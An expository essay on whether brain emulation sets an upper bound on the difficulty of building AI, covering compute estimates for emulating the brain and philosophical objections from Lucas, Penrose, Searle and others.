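# Upper bounds on the difficulty of AI from brain emulation and other feasibility arguments

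## What it means to set a bound on how hard AI is

An upper bound on the difficulty of artificial intelligence (AI) is an amount of resources that would certainly be enough to build it. Some forecasters try to derive one from the human brain, because it is a physical system that already does what they want a machine to do. If engineers can copy a brain into software with a given amount of resources, then building AI takes at most that amount, whatever other ways of building it there may turn out to be.

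A whole brain emulation, or brain emulation for short, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce what that brain does. Engineers would build it from a scan of the brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for the technology, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches only the outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none.

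Developers can also build AI by designing or training it directly for capability, without copying a particular brain. All of today's AI systems are purpose-built in this way. The ceiling argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning an AI system that can do the full range of human intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions of AGI, and the choice among them can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey that the paper discusses, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to use the machines.

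One half of the argument is that brains exist, which shows that such a thing is possible whether or not anyone knows how to build another. The half about C concerns how difficult AI could be. The philosopher David Chalmers uses emulation to argue that AI will come, not to estimate its difficulty. Fabiano's *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI* sets out his reasoning in four steps. Spigler (2018) makes the claim about difficulty almost in passing in *The Temporal Singularity*. He writes that the highest estimates of the computation needed for AGI come from detailed emulation, which is unlikely to be the most efficient route, so those estimates "may thus constitute an upper-bound". The bound remains uncertain because nobody has yet shown that emulation works.

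### Upper and lower bounds in sorting

Computer scientists have worked out the difference between "enough" and "necessary" most clearly for simple problems such as sorting. One slow way to sort a shuffled list of n different numbers is to find the smallest, set it aside, find the smallest of the rest, and continue until none are left. This takes at most n passes with fewer than n comparisons in each, so n² comparisons are always enough, or 1,000,000 for n = 1,000. Understanding this one procedure is sufficient to establish the upper bound, however many other procedures there are.

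A better procedure, merge sort, sorts small blocks and then merges them in pairs. It needs about n log₂ n comparisons, which is about 10,000 for 1,000 items, since log₂ 1,000 is just under 10. The upper bound of a million was therefore correct but about a hundred times too high.

Could some cleverer method manage with 1,000? No amount of trying out methods can rule this out, because the next one might succeed. A lower bound, a cost below which no method whatever can succeed, needs an argument that covers every method at once. For sorting by comparison there is one:

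1. A list of n different numbers can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the method has to tell all of them apart, because each needs a different rearrangement.
2. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can separate at most 2ᵏ cases.
3. The method therefore needs 2ᵏ ≥ n!, or k ≥ log₂(n!). For n = 1,000 that is 8,530 comparisons in the worst case, and for large n the figure grows in step with n log₂ n.

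Merge sort gives an upper bound and this proof gives a lower bound, so the true minimum for 1,000 items lies within a narrow range. But the proof covers only methods that compare items with one another. If the list holds whole numbers from a small range, a program can count how often each value occurs and write the list out in order without comparing any two items. A lower bound therefore applies only to the methods its proof covers, and a lower bound on the difficulty of intelligence would have to cover ways of thinking that nobody has yet imagined.

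No useful proof exists of the minimum computation that intelligence requires. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to building a bridge. A builder who wants to know whether she has enough bricks to cross a river counts 100,000 in a bridge that already crosses it. She then knows that 100,000 is enough, but not whether half as many would do, because she has studied one bridge and not the limits of bridge-building. Carlsmith reports that the researcher Paul Christiano expects the brain's methods to be close to the most efficient possible for at least some tasks that use most of its resources. If so, the minimum would be close to the amount of computation the brain uses, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

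### Adding within a method, choosing between methods

Within one method every step must succeed, so the method costs the sum of its steps:

cost(m) = cost(step 1) + cost(step 2) + … + cost(step k)

If any step of a method is impossible, the method can't set an upper bound on how hard AI is, however easy the other steps are. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides brain emulation into scanning a particular brain and working out how the scanned parts function. Zanichelli and colleagues divide it into recording the activity of living brains, mapping their structure, and building a model that runs and has a body to act through. The map, called a connectome, covers the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

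Leaving out a step makes a method look cheaper than it is. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 in the original roundworm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at the zebrafish price a human connectome would cost about $8.6 trillion. That figure is not an upper bound on the cost of a human emulation, because it leaves out the recording and the modelling and assumes that human neurons are as easy to trace as larval zebrafish neurons. The size and complicated shapes of mammalian neurons make the tracing harder to check.

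Across methods the rule is different. Nobody has to use them all, so the cheapest one that works sets the difficulty, and for any working method m:

difficulty ≤ cost(m)

It follows that a new method can lower the difficulty of AI or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. If brain emulation turned out to be impossible, we would lose the upper bound based on it, but AI would be exactly as hard as before. Even if emulation needs a lot of resources, that is no evidence that AI does. For energy, for example, Sandberg (2016) argues in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* that the needs of purpose-built AI may have little to do with those of a brain emulation, unless the human way of thinking happens to be the best or the easiest to implement.

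The rule compares the resources that methods would need, which are not always the resources people will use. The method that needs the least may go undiscovered for a century. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) accepts that AGI is possible with a human brain's worth of computation, but treats how much the first AGIs built will require as a separate question. An upper bound applies to real projects only when somebody knows the method behind it and can use it.

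### How strong the evidence for a bound is

The inequality depends on what counts as "working", a word people have applied to methods with very different evidence behind them. The weakest evidence is a working example alone, such as the brain. Scientists have measured features such as its neuron count and its power use of about 20 watts, but neither measurement is an estimate of what software would need to do the same work. Carlsmith compares this case to a builder who has only bricks and wants to budget for a bridge using an old steel one as a guide. She first has to work out how many bricks do the job of a given amount of steel.

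A procedure known in principle sets a better bound than a bare example. Sandberg and Bostrom base emulation on the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer) can compute anything that a physical system can. If the thesis is true and brain activity is a computation, then some program reproduces it, though they add that this does not make the program feasible to run. Their other main claim is that the people making the copy would need a full record of the brain's low-level parts and the rules by which those parts change, but would not need to understand intelligence. Emulation is appealing as an upper bound mostly because it replaces the open-ended problem of explaining thought with a list of engineering tasks. The list does not quantify the difficulty of those tasks, however, and in a later working paper Sandberg (2014) called emulation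 "possibly not even feasible in theory".

Estimating how much computation the procedure needs gives the first usable number. These estimates usually measure total work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer, and speed in FLOP/s, operations per second. The amount an emulation needs depends heavily on whether the model has to represent neurons, synapses or individual molecules to behave like the original. Carlsmith estimated what would match the brain's performance by any means, not only emulation. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and put less than a 10% chance on more than 10²¹ FLOP/s being required, but he asked readers to treat these numbers as tentative.

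A figure like his 10¹⁵ is a soft upper bound, meaning an amount of computation that is probably enough, because the procedure behind it is likely but not known to work. Such a bound comes with a probability, so picking the smallest of several bounds is not enough to combine them. Sandberg and Bostrom also adopt a useful standard from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who asks anyone designing an untested technology to list the assumptions that have not been checked in a laboratory and experiments that would check them. Readers need such a list to judge how soft a bound is.

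The strongest evidence for such a bound is that someone has carried out the procedure, because this shows that its steps work together and that the resources used were enough. Nobody has yet done this for brain emulation, even with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose connectome has been available since 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith noted that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. In 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues described simulated worms with bodies that reproduce some basic behaviours. They also found that no research group had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, in enough detail to pick out single signals from single cells. The largest piece of human brain that researchers have imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and they have fully checked 104 of its roughly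 16,000 cells.

Human brain emulation is therefore a procedure known in outline, with estimates of the resources needed for some steps and guesses for the others. A complete solution would be a full procedure that people know will produce the capability if they carry out every step. Until brain emulation meets that standard, the C in the simple argument is a soft upper bound at best.

### What "difficulty" measures

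Even a firm number is a bound only on the thing it counts. "How hard is AI?" can be a question about any of these:

- the computation needed to run a mind, in FLOP/s
- the computation needed to create one, in total FLOP
- money
- calendar time
- knowledge that nobody yet has

Creating an AI system can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times more. Emulation avoids training because the copy would start with whatever the original person had learned, though it would require scanning and reconstructing the brain. So a bound on the computation needed to run an emulation is not a bound on the computation needed to train a purpose-built system with the same abilities. Forecasters do connect the two by treating the brain's computation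 as a biological anchor, a quantity taken from biology that helps to estimate what AI needs, and reasoning from there to the computation needed for training. That step requires premises about how machines learn, which the existence of brains does not establish.

Converting a bound in FLOP/s into hardware, and then into money, adds further uncertainty. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top-end AI chip is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. Carlsmith lists a graphics processor with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at about $10,000, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at about $1 billion. Fugaku cost 25 times as much per FLOP/s, partly because its budget included developing the technology. The same bound in FLOP/s could therefore give very different bounds in dollars,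 even within a single year, depending on which hardware is priced.

Calendar time does not add up the way budgets do. When two teams work in parallel, their total cost is the sum of their budgets, but the time taken is the longer of their two schedules. More money also does little to shorten some delays, such as waiting for an animal to grow or a factory to open. An estimate in calendar time must also specify which event it refers to. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment and from its effects on society, and they cite research on American manufacturing in which productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades.

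Missing knowledge is the hardest of the five to bound, because nobody has a unit for it. By Carlsmith's figures, Fugaku in 2020 was 400 times faster than the speed he thought probably sufficient to match a brain, but nobody had the software to make it do so. Emulation was supposed to need less new knowledge than other routes, and perhaps it does, but its supporters still have to find out which biological details a model can safely omit. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the importance of features such as gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells), glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and particular proteins remains poorly understood, and they expect that only experiments will settle it.

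## Showing that a copied brain would count as AI

The price of a brain emulation is a bound on the difficulty of AI only if a finished emulation would be AI. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argues that it would be:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate this machine, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

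Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine, and he sees no reason to think the brain is an exception. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He thinks people will be able to do this because they can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like, and because science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. To get from emulation to AI, he then needs only the premise that anything reproducing approximate human behaviour is AI, which he defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

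That is a lower standard than AGI. An emulation copies a particular person and starts with only that person's skills, so a copied tax lawyer can't design aircraft. To cover the full range of intellectual work, engineers would have to copy people from many professions or give the copies time to study. The argument also doesn't show that AI can exceed human level. Chalmers notes that past a certain point, a better emulation of a brain is not more intelligent, so going further would require another method, which emulated researchers on fast hardware might help find.

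### "Before long" and "absent defeaters"

"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers chose this loose deadline to make the premises easier to accept. He himself thought there was a better than even chance of human-level AI before 2100.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking about an earlier talk of his interpreted "absent defeaters" as covering anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that AI will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers rules this reading out in the 2010 paper. If emulation were scientifically impossible, for example, that would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater, because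 people would never have had the capacity.

A forecaster has to estimate how likely defeaters are, as Prinz (2013) points out, but someone who only wants an upper bound does not, because the bound concerns what would be enough if people tried. It matters a great deal for a bound, though, whether people who know how to emulate a brain but can't afford it count as lacking the capacity or as having it and facing a defeater. Chalmers writes in a footnote that resource limits could fall on either side of the line and that little in his paper depends on it. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he counts them as defeaters. His conclusion could then be true even if one emulation cost more than the whole world earns in a year, so the argument can show that a copied brain would be a solution but not how much it would cost.

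### Thought that no computer could carry out

The best-known argument that the mind is not a machine comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements:

1. For any consistent formal system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is unprovable in the system".
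2. If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false, and Lucas holds that a consistent system proves only truths. The system therefore can't prove it. Since that is what the sentence states, the sentence is true.
3. Every machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system. So for every such machine that can do arithmetic without contradicting itself, there is a true sentence that it can't produce.
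4. A human mind can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine's axioms does not help, because the enlarged machine has a new unprovable sentence. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had objected that people make mistakes too, and that outdoing one machine does not mean outdoing all of them. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are better. He accepted that the question the machine cannot answer may be trivial, and that machines might outdo people in nearly every other respect.

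Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds the mistake in the claim that a mind can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning applies only to consistent systems, so a person can conclude only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, which the system can also prove. To do better, the person would have to see that the system is consistent. But a system that captured all of someone's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and there is no reason to expect anyone to see that it is consistent by inspecting it.

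The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose tried to close this gap in his book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He argued that any such system consists of axioms and rules, and that we could check each one, because we would hardly rely on rules we found dubious. Chalmers answers that a simulated brain would look nothing like a list of axioms. Logicians can convert any program that accepts or rejects statements into axioms and rules, but the resulting rules might be as hard to understand as the original program.

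Chalmers takes a second argument of Penrose's more seriously. Suppose I know that a formal system F captures my reasoning. I also know that my reasoning is sound, so I know that F is sound and stays sound when I add the true statement "I am F" to it. I can then see that the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system is true, although the enlarged system can't prove it. But because I know that I am F, the enlarged system captures my reasoning, so it should be able to prove the sentence. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that no formal system captures human reasoning.

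Chalmers instead blames the assumption that I know for certain that my reasoning is sound. He shows, adapting a result in logic with help from Daryl McCullough, that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any mention of computers. His argument uses a sentence G that means "I do not believe G". If I believed G, G would be false. Since I am certain that my reasoning is sound, I conclude that I do not believe G. But that is what G means, so I now believe G, and G is false. A mind that was not computable would reach the same contradiction, so the contradiction is no evidence that human minds are not computable.

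These replies defeat the proofs, but they do not show that a computer can do everything a brain does. Chalmers's fallback is that nothing in his argument requires the AI to be a computer. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, describes Penrose as claiming that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics. But Penrose still thinks that the brain runs on physical processes, and if it does, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same ones. Similarly, Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalls that he meant to show that minds are not Turing machines, and engineers can build things that are not Turing machines.

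The fallback does not work against a strong form of dualism, in which something non-physical helps control behaviour and engineers cannot reproduce it. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for other kinds of dualism, sees little evidence for this one. He still calls it perhaps the most important remaining objection and does not regard the matter as settled.

### The brain as a complex system

Even if the brain is a machine, it may be too complicated for anyone to model. Landgrebe and Smith argue this in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), and Rapaport (2023) critiques their argument step by step in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Such an emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do, and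 they believe nobody can have one, because the brain is a complex system in a technical sense. Averaging such a system's behaviour over space and time loses information about it, and what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. They claim that no predictive model fits the data from such a system, and that even an approximate model diverges from reality exponentially fast. They conclude that AGI is impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

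Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that nobody can do it yet. He contrasts their argument with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can do this, including programs that nobody has written. Landgrebe and Smith survey the kinds of mathematical model that exist today. They dismiss the possibility of new kinds because, they say, it would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and because the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it impossible. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. The claim that no method will ever work is the most extreme possible lower bound on the difficulty of AI, and they have no proof of it.

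His other reply is that the model doesn't have to be perfect. Engineers work with fluids without being able to track every molecule, and people cope with a complex world using very incomplete knowledge of it. Exponential drift is also a much weaker objection because Chalmers requires only approximate patterns of behaviour. A tiny error would soon have the copy saying things the original would not have said at that moment, much as tiny errors ruin a weather forecast for a particular day next month, but a copy that gave a different sensible answer would still be intelligent. The dangerous errors are those that build up until the copy no longer behaves like a healthy person. Nobody has run a human emulation, so we don't know how hard those errors are to avoid.

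Rapaport's defence supports AI in general more than it supports the bound. He doesn't think that AI researchers need to emulate the brain, since they can aim for the same abilities by other means. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who say that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough, when there are rockets. If he is right, AGI could be possible even if brain emulation isn't, but that doesn't support an upper bound calculated from the difficulty of emulating a brain. Such a bound needs positive evidence that a model of the brain would work, not just the lack of a proof that it wouldn't.

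Chalmers does offer a positive reason, claiming that people can simulate microphysical processes as closely as they like. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the paper, reports that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies this. Even if Chalmers is right about the physics, his reason best supports the most demanding kind of emulation, a model that follows the brain's smallest physical parts. A model built from whole neurons would be far less demanding, but nothing in the physics guarantees that it would behave like a brain. In guesses that he admits "are not science", Chalmers expects simulations of individual cells and their connections to be very good by 2100, and allows another century for whatever else inside the neurons, or in the brain's overall architecture, turns out to matter.

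### Simulated intelligence and real intelligence

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block made a different objection in the early 1980s. They argued that even if engineers can emulate a brain, the emulation would not necessarily have a mind or be intelligent. Searle agreed that the brain is a machine, and Rapaport quotes him saying so, but he objected to treating a simulation as the real thing. A detailed computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and a simulated brain might similarly reproduce all the steps of thought without understanding anything.

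Rapaport answers that emulating an activity sometimes amounts to actually doing it, especially when the activity consists of handling information. For example, a program that imitates a pocket calculator really does add. The two sides disagree about whether thinking is more like adding or more like raining, which a program can only simulate. Measuring the copy's behaviour would not settle this, because both sides can agree on everything the copy does.

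A bound on capability does not depend on whether the copy understands anything in Searle's sense. Chalmers believes that a copy with the same internal computational structure would have the same understanding and consciousness, but he sets this view aside for the emulation argument. There he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, meaning the physical outputs that a system produces, and by dispositions, meaning what it would do in situations that have not come up. Without dispositions, a recording of a clever conversation would count as intelligent. If a copy can find a proof, explain it and correct it when a colleague spots a mistake, then the resources that went into the copy were enough to produce those abilities.

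This standard makes the step from emulation to AI true almost by definition, so the argument depends more on the claim that people will be able to make an emulation. By Chalmers's definition, a model with the right connections and lifelike electrical activity that can't hold a conversation would not count as an emulation at all. We therefore couldn't infer from the money spent on it how much would have been enough to make one.

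### Body, surroundings and upbringing

Some critics deny that a brain by itself is intelligent. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen holds that the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment, and Awret reports that Heylighen also doubts that anyone can simulate senses that evolution has refined for hundreds of millions of years. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn considers culture similarly important. In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers says that if these things are essential, engineers can give the emulation a robot body and let it live among other intelligent beings, or simulate the body and its surroundings along with the brain. He concedes that this may take more resources than emulating the brain alone, and raises his guess from two centuries to three to allow for it.

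The critics are right about what a complete solution has to contain. A living brain receives signals from the eyes, ears, skin and gut, sends signals to the muscles, and depends on blood whose hormones and sugar affect how it works. Engineers who left all of this out would have copied a person in total isolation, and could not expect that person to do useful work. Besides the scan and the model of the brain, they would need to supply at least:

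- inputs that stand in for the senses and for the chemical state of the body
- outputs that let the copy speak, type or move
- surroundings that respond to what it does, including people to work with

How elaborate these must be depends on the work. Adults who become paralysed from the neck down can still do intellectual work, which suggests that a copy could do it without most bodily movement. However, their bodies still supply their brains, and they learned about the world before they were paralysed.

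The choice between a robot and a simulated world also affects how much computing power is needed. The real world and its culture already exist, so they don't have to be simulated for a robot. But a robot that has to follow a conversation needs an emulation that runs at about the speed of a human brain. If the hardware can run the emulation at only a hundredth of that speed, the surroundings must slow down to match, which is possible only if they are simulated.

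Human intelligence also takes years of upbringing. Turing (1950) suggested simulating a child's mind and then educating it, and Rapaport thinks an AGI may have to grow up in human society to acquire social and ethical abilities. He says this would require a new theory of learning. Such an upbringing could take a long time even on fast hardware. A simulated child running at ten times normal speed would hear its human teachers talk at a tenth of normal speed, so it would spend most of its extra time waiting for them.

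Copying an adult avoids this, because parents and teachers have already educated the person being scanned. But if learning leaves traces that the scanner misses, the copy will lack part of that education. The copy must also be able to keep learning, because a month's research requires remembering earlier results. The engineers therefore have to reproduce both the brain's state at the time of the scan and the way experience changes a brain.

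### What each objection would do to the bound

If Landgrebe and Smith are right that no model can capture a brain, the upper bound based on emulation disappears. If they are also right that emulation is the only way to build human-level AI, nobody can build it. Strong dualism would also remove the bound. Chalmers accepts that if human intelligence depends on something non-physical that engineers can't reproduce, human-level AI of any kind may be impossible.

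How Penrose's view would affect a bound depends on the bound's unit. An estimate in FLOP/s is valid only if a digital computer can do what the brain does, so if thought relies on physics that no computer can simulate, no number of FLOP/s would be enough. A bound in money might still hold, since engineers could perhaps build a device that uses the same physics. But nobody could estimate that bound until physicists had discovered the physics, so forecasters couldn't use it before then.

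Heylighen's objection raises the upper bound on the difficulty of AI but doesn't remove it, provided that engineers can build or simulate what he says is missing. It is unclear how much the bound rises. Adding a keyboard and a voice to an emulated brain would be almost no extra work, whereas simulating a society might be harder than emulating the brain itself.

The bound would stay the same even if Searle is right about understanding. Whether the copy is conscious could affect a society's decision to make one, and a refusal would be a defeater in Chalmers's sense, but it wouldn't change how hard the copy would be to make. Lucas's argument would hardly affect the bound either. The only weakness he claims to have proved in a machine is that it can't produce a certain sentence of arithmetic as true, and a copy with only that weakness could still do almost any intellectual job that people do.

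## Estimating the computation a brain emulation needs

Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer can perform any cognitive task that a brain can, and asks how powerful it has to be. The usual way to get a number is to count the brain's signals. A neuron sends a signal as a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to junctions called synapses, where it affects other neurons. Someone who knows how many spikes reach synapses each second, and how many operations it takes to model the effect of one, can multiply them:

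FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at a synapse

Carlsmith uses about 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. At the cheapest, modelling a spike's effect takes one addition, because the spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a certain amount. He allows up to 100 FLOP in case the way this effect builds up and fades also matters. The results are:

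- low: 10¹¹ × 10³ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high: 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Earlier estimates of this kind ranged from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second, mainly because they used different synapse counts and firing rates. Several used a rate of around 100 spikes per second. Some neurons can fire that fast, but Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons averaging just 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

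The formula also assumes that the computer computes nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and an update every millisecond, even one FLOP per update requires 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. This programming choice alone can raise the estimate a thousandfold or more.

### How the level of detail changes the estimate

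This calculation reduces a synapse to a single number and ignores most of the chemistry inside a neuron. If the missing details affect behaviour, an emulation will have to include them. In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom sort brain models into eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme by John Fiala. From level 4 to level 9, each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | What the model represents | Time steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) |
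|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them | no estimate | no estimate | 0.00003 |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Spikes and changing synapses | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
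| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10⁸ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 10⁹ |
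| 10. Single molecules | The position and movement of each molecule | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | 10¹³–10²⁰ | no estimate | no estimate |

The required computation rises so steeply because smaller parts are more numerous and change faster. A level 5 model divides neurons into compartments, short pieces that each have their own voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom multiply 10¹⁵ compartments by 1,000 FLOP per step and 10,000 steps per second to get 10²² FLOP/s. At level 10, they multiply 10²⁵ molecules by 1,000 FLOP per step and 10¹⁵ steps per second to get 10⁴³ FLOP/s. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and at least one contains an error. The roadmap's inputs for level 4 are 10¹⁵ connections, 10 FLOP per step and 1,000 steps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s rather than the printed 10¹⁸.

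The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that emulation would need a model between levels 4 and 6, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 and 9, even if later ones could mostly run at level 4 or 5. The poll is weak evidence because the roadmap lists only 13 participants and, as Carlsmith points out, people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are not a random sample of experts.

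Whether any of these levels is enough depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system's large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details of its smallest parts. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its bits, without modelling the currents in its circuits. In a turbulent fluid, however, small eddies affect large ones, so a model that leaves out the small ones gives wrong results. A model of the brain will work if it is built at a scale where the finer details stop mattering. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains have no such scale.

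### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate how much computation is enough to match a brain's abilities. His "mechanistic method" starts from the brain's parts, as the calculation above does. He argues that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out everything else in the cell.

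Besides the effects of spikes at synapses, such a model has to work out when each neuron fires. The cost for the whole brain depends on how it does this:

- about 10¹³ FLOP/s with the simple units that artificial neural networks use
- about 10¹⁵ with a model by Eugene Izhikevich that reproduces many known firing patterns
- about 10¹⁷ with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane
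- about 10²¹ with a large artificial neural network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a detailed model of one cortical neuron

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are probably more detailed than necessary. Simpler models have had some success at predicting the spikes of real neurons, though mostly in tissue kept in a dish or in the retina. Evidence also suggests that exact parameter values matter less than one might expect. About 30 neurons in a crab's or lobster's stomach produce a rhythm that controls its muscles, and simulations with very different synapse strengths produce much the same rhythm.

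The result of Beniaguev and colleagues is the best evidence Carlsmith found for a much higher figure. Their network needed seven layers to predict the neuron's output to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith is cautious about the result because a smaller network might also succeed, and because the computation needed to predict a system doesn't measure what the system can do. For example, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but this doesn't show that a hurricane can do a supercomputer's work, and it can't.

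Learning also takes computation, because experience changes the synapses. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for this each time a spike reaches a synapse. This is a guess, as neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. He expects other kinds of signalling to add little. Glia, for example, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. His range for the mechanistic method is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

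The functional method avoids most of this biology. It measures how much computation a computer uses to do the job of one part of the brain, where computers can already do that job, and scales up to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that doing the retina's work takes 10⁹ calculations per second, or about 100 calculations, ten times a second, for each of the million or so fibres in the optic nerve. He multiplied this by about 100,000 to get 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

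Moravec's method assumes that he described the retina's job correctly and that the rest of the brain is similar to the retina. Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation a year later and got 10¹² to 10¹⁴. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output more closely need far more computation. Carlsmith's range for networks that imitate neurons starts at 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, the million cells that feed the optic nerve would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, and scaling up to the whole brain as Moravec did would give 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

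In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a mechanistic estimate of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In 2005 he added functional estimates. One used a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The simulation needed 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, so 10¹¹ neurons would need 10¹⁵. Another, based on software that locates sounds, gave 10¹⁴. Carlsmith gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones, but he takes those based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his mechanistic range isn't much too low.

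Physics provides a third method, the limit method. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Sandberg's published figure is about twice as high because he used a lower value for the minimum energy. If an equivalent computer program erases at least one bit per FLOP, it needs at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed this kind of limit, but he doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Some physical processes use very little energy but take a great deal of computation to simulate.

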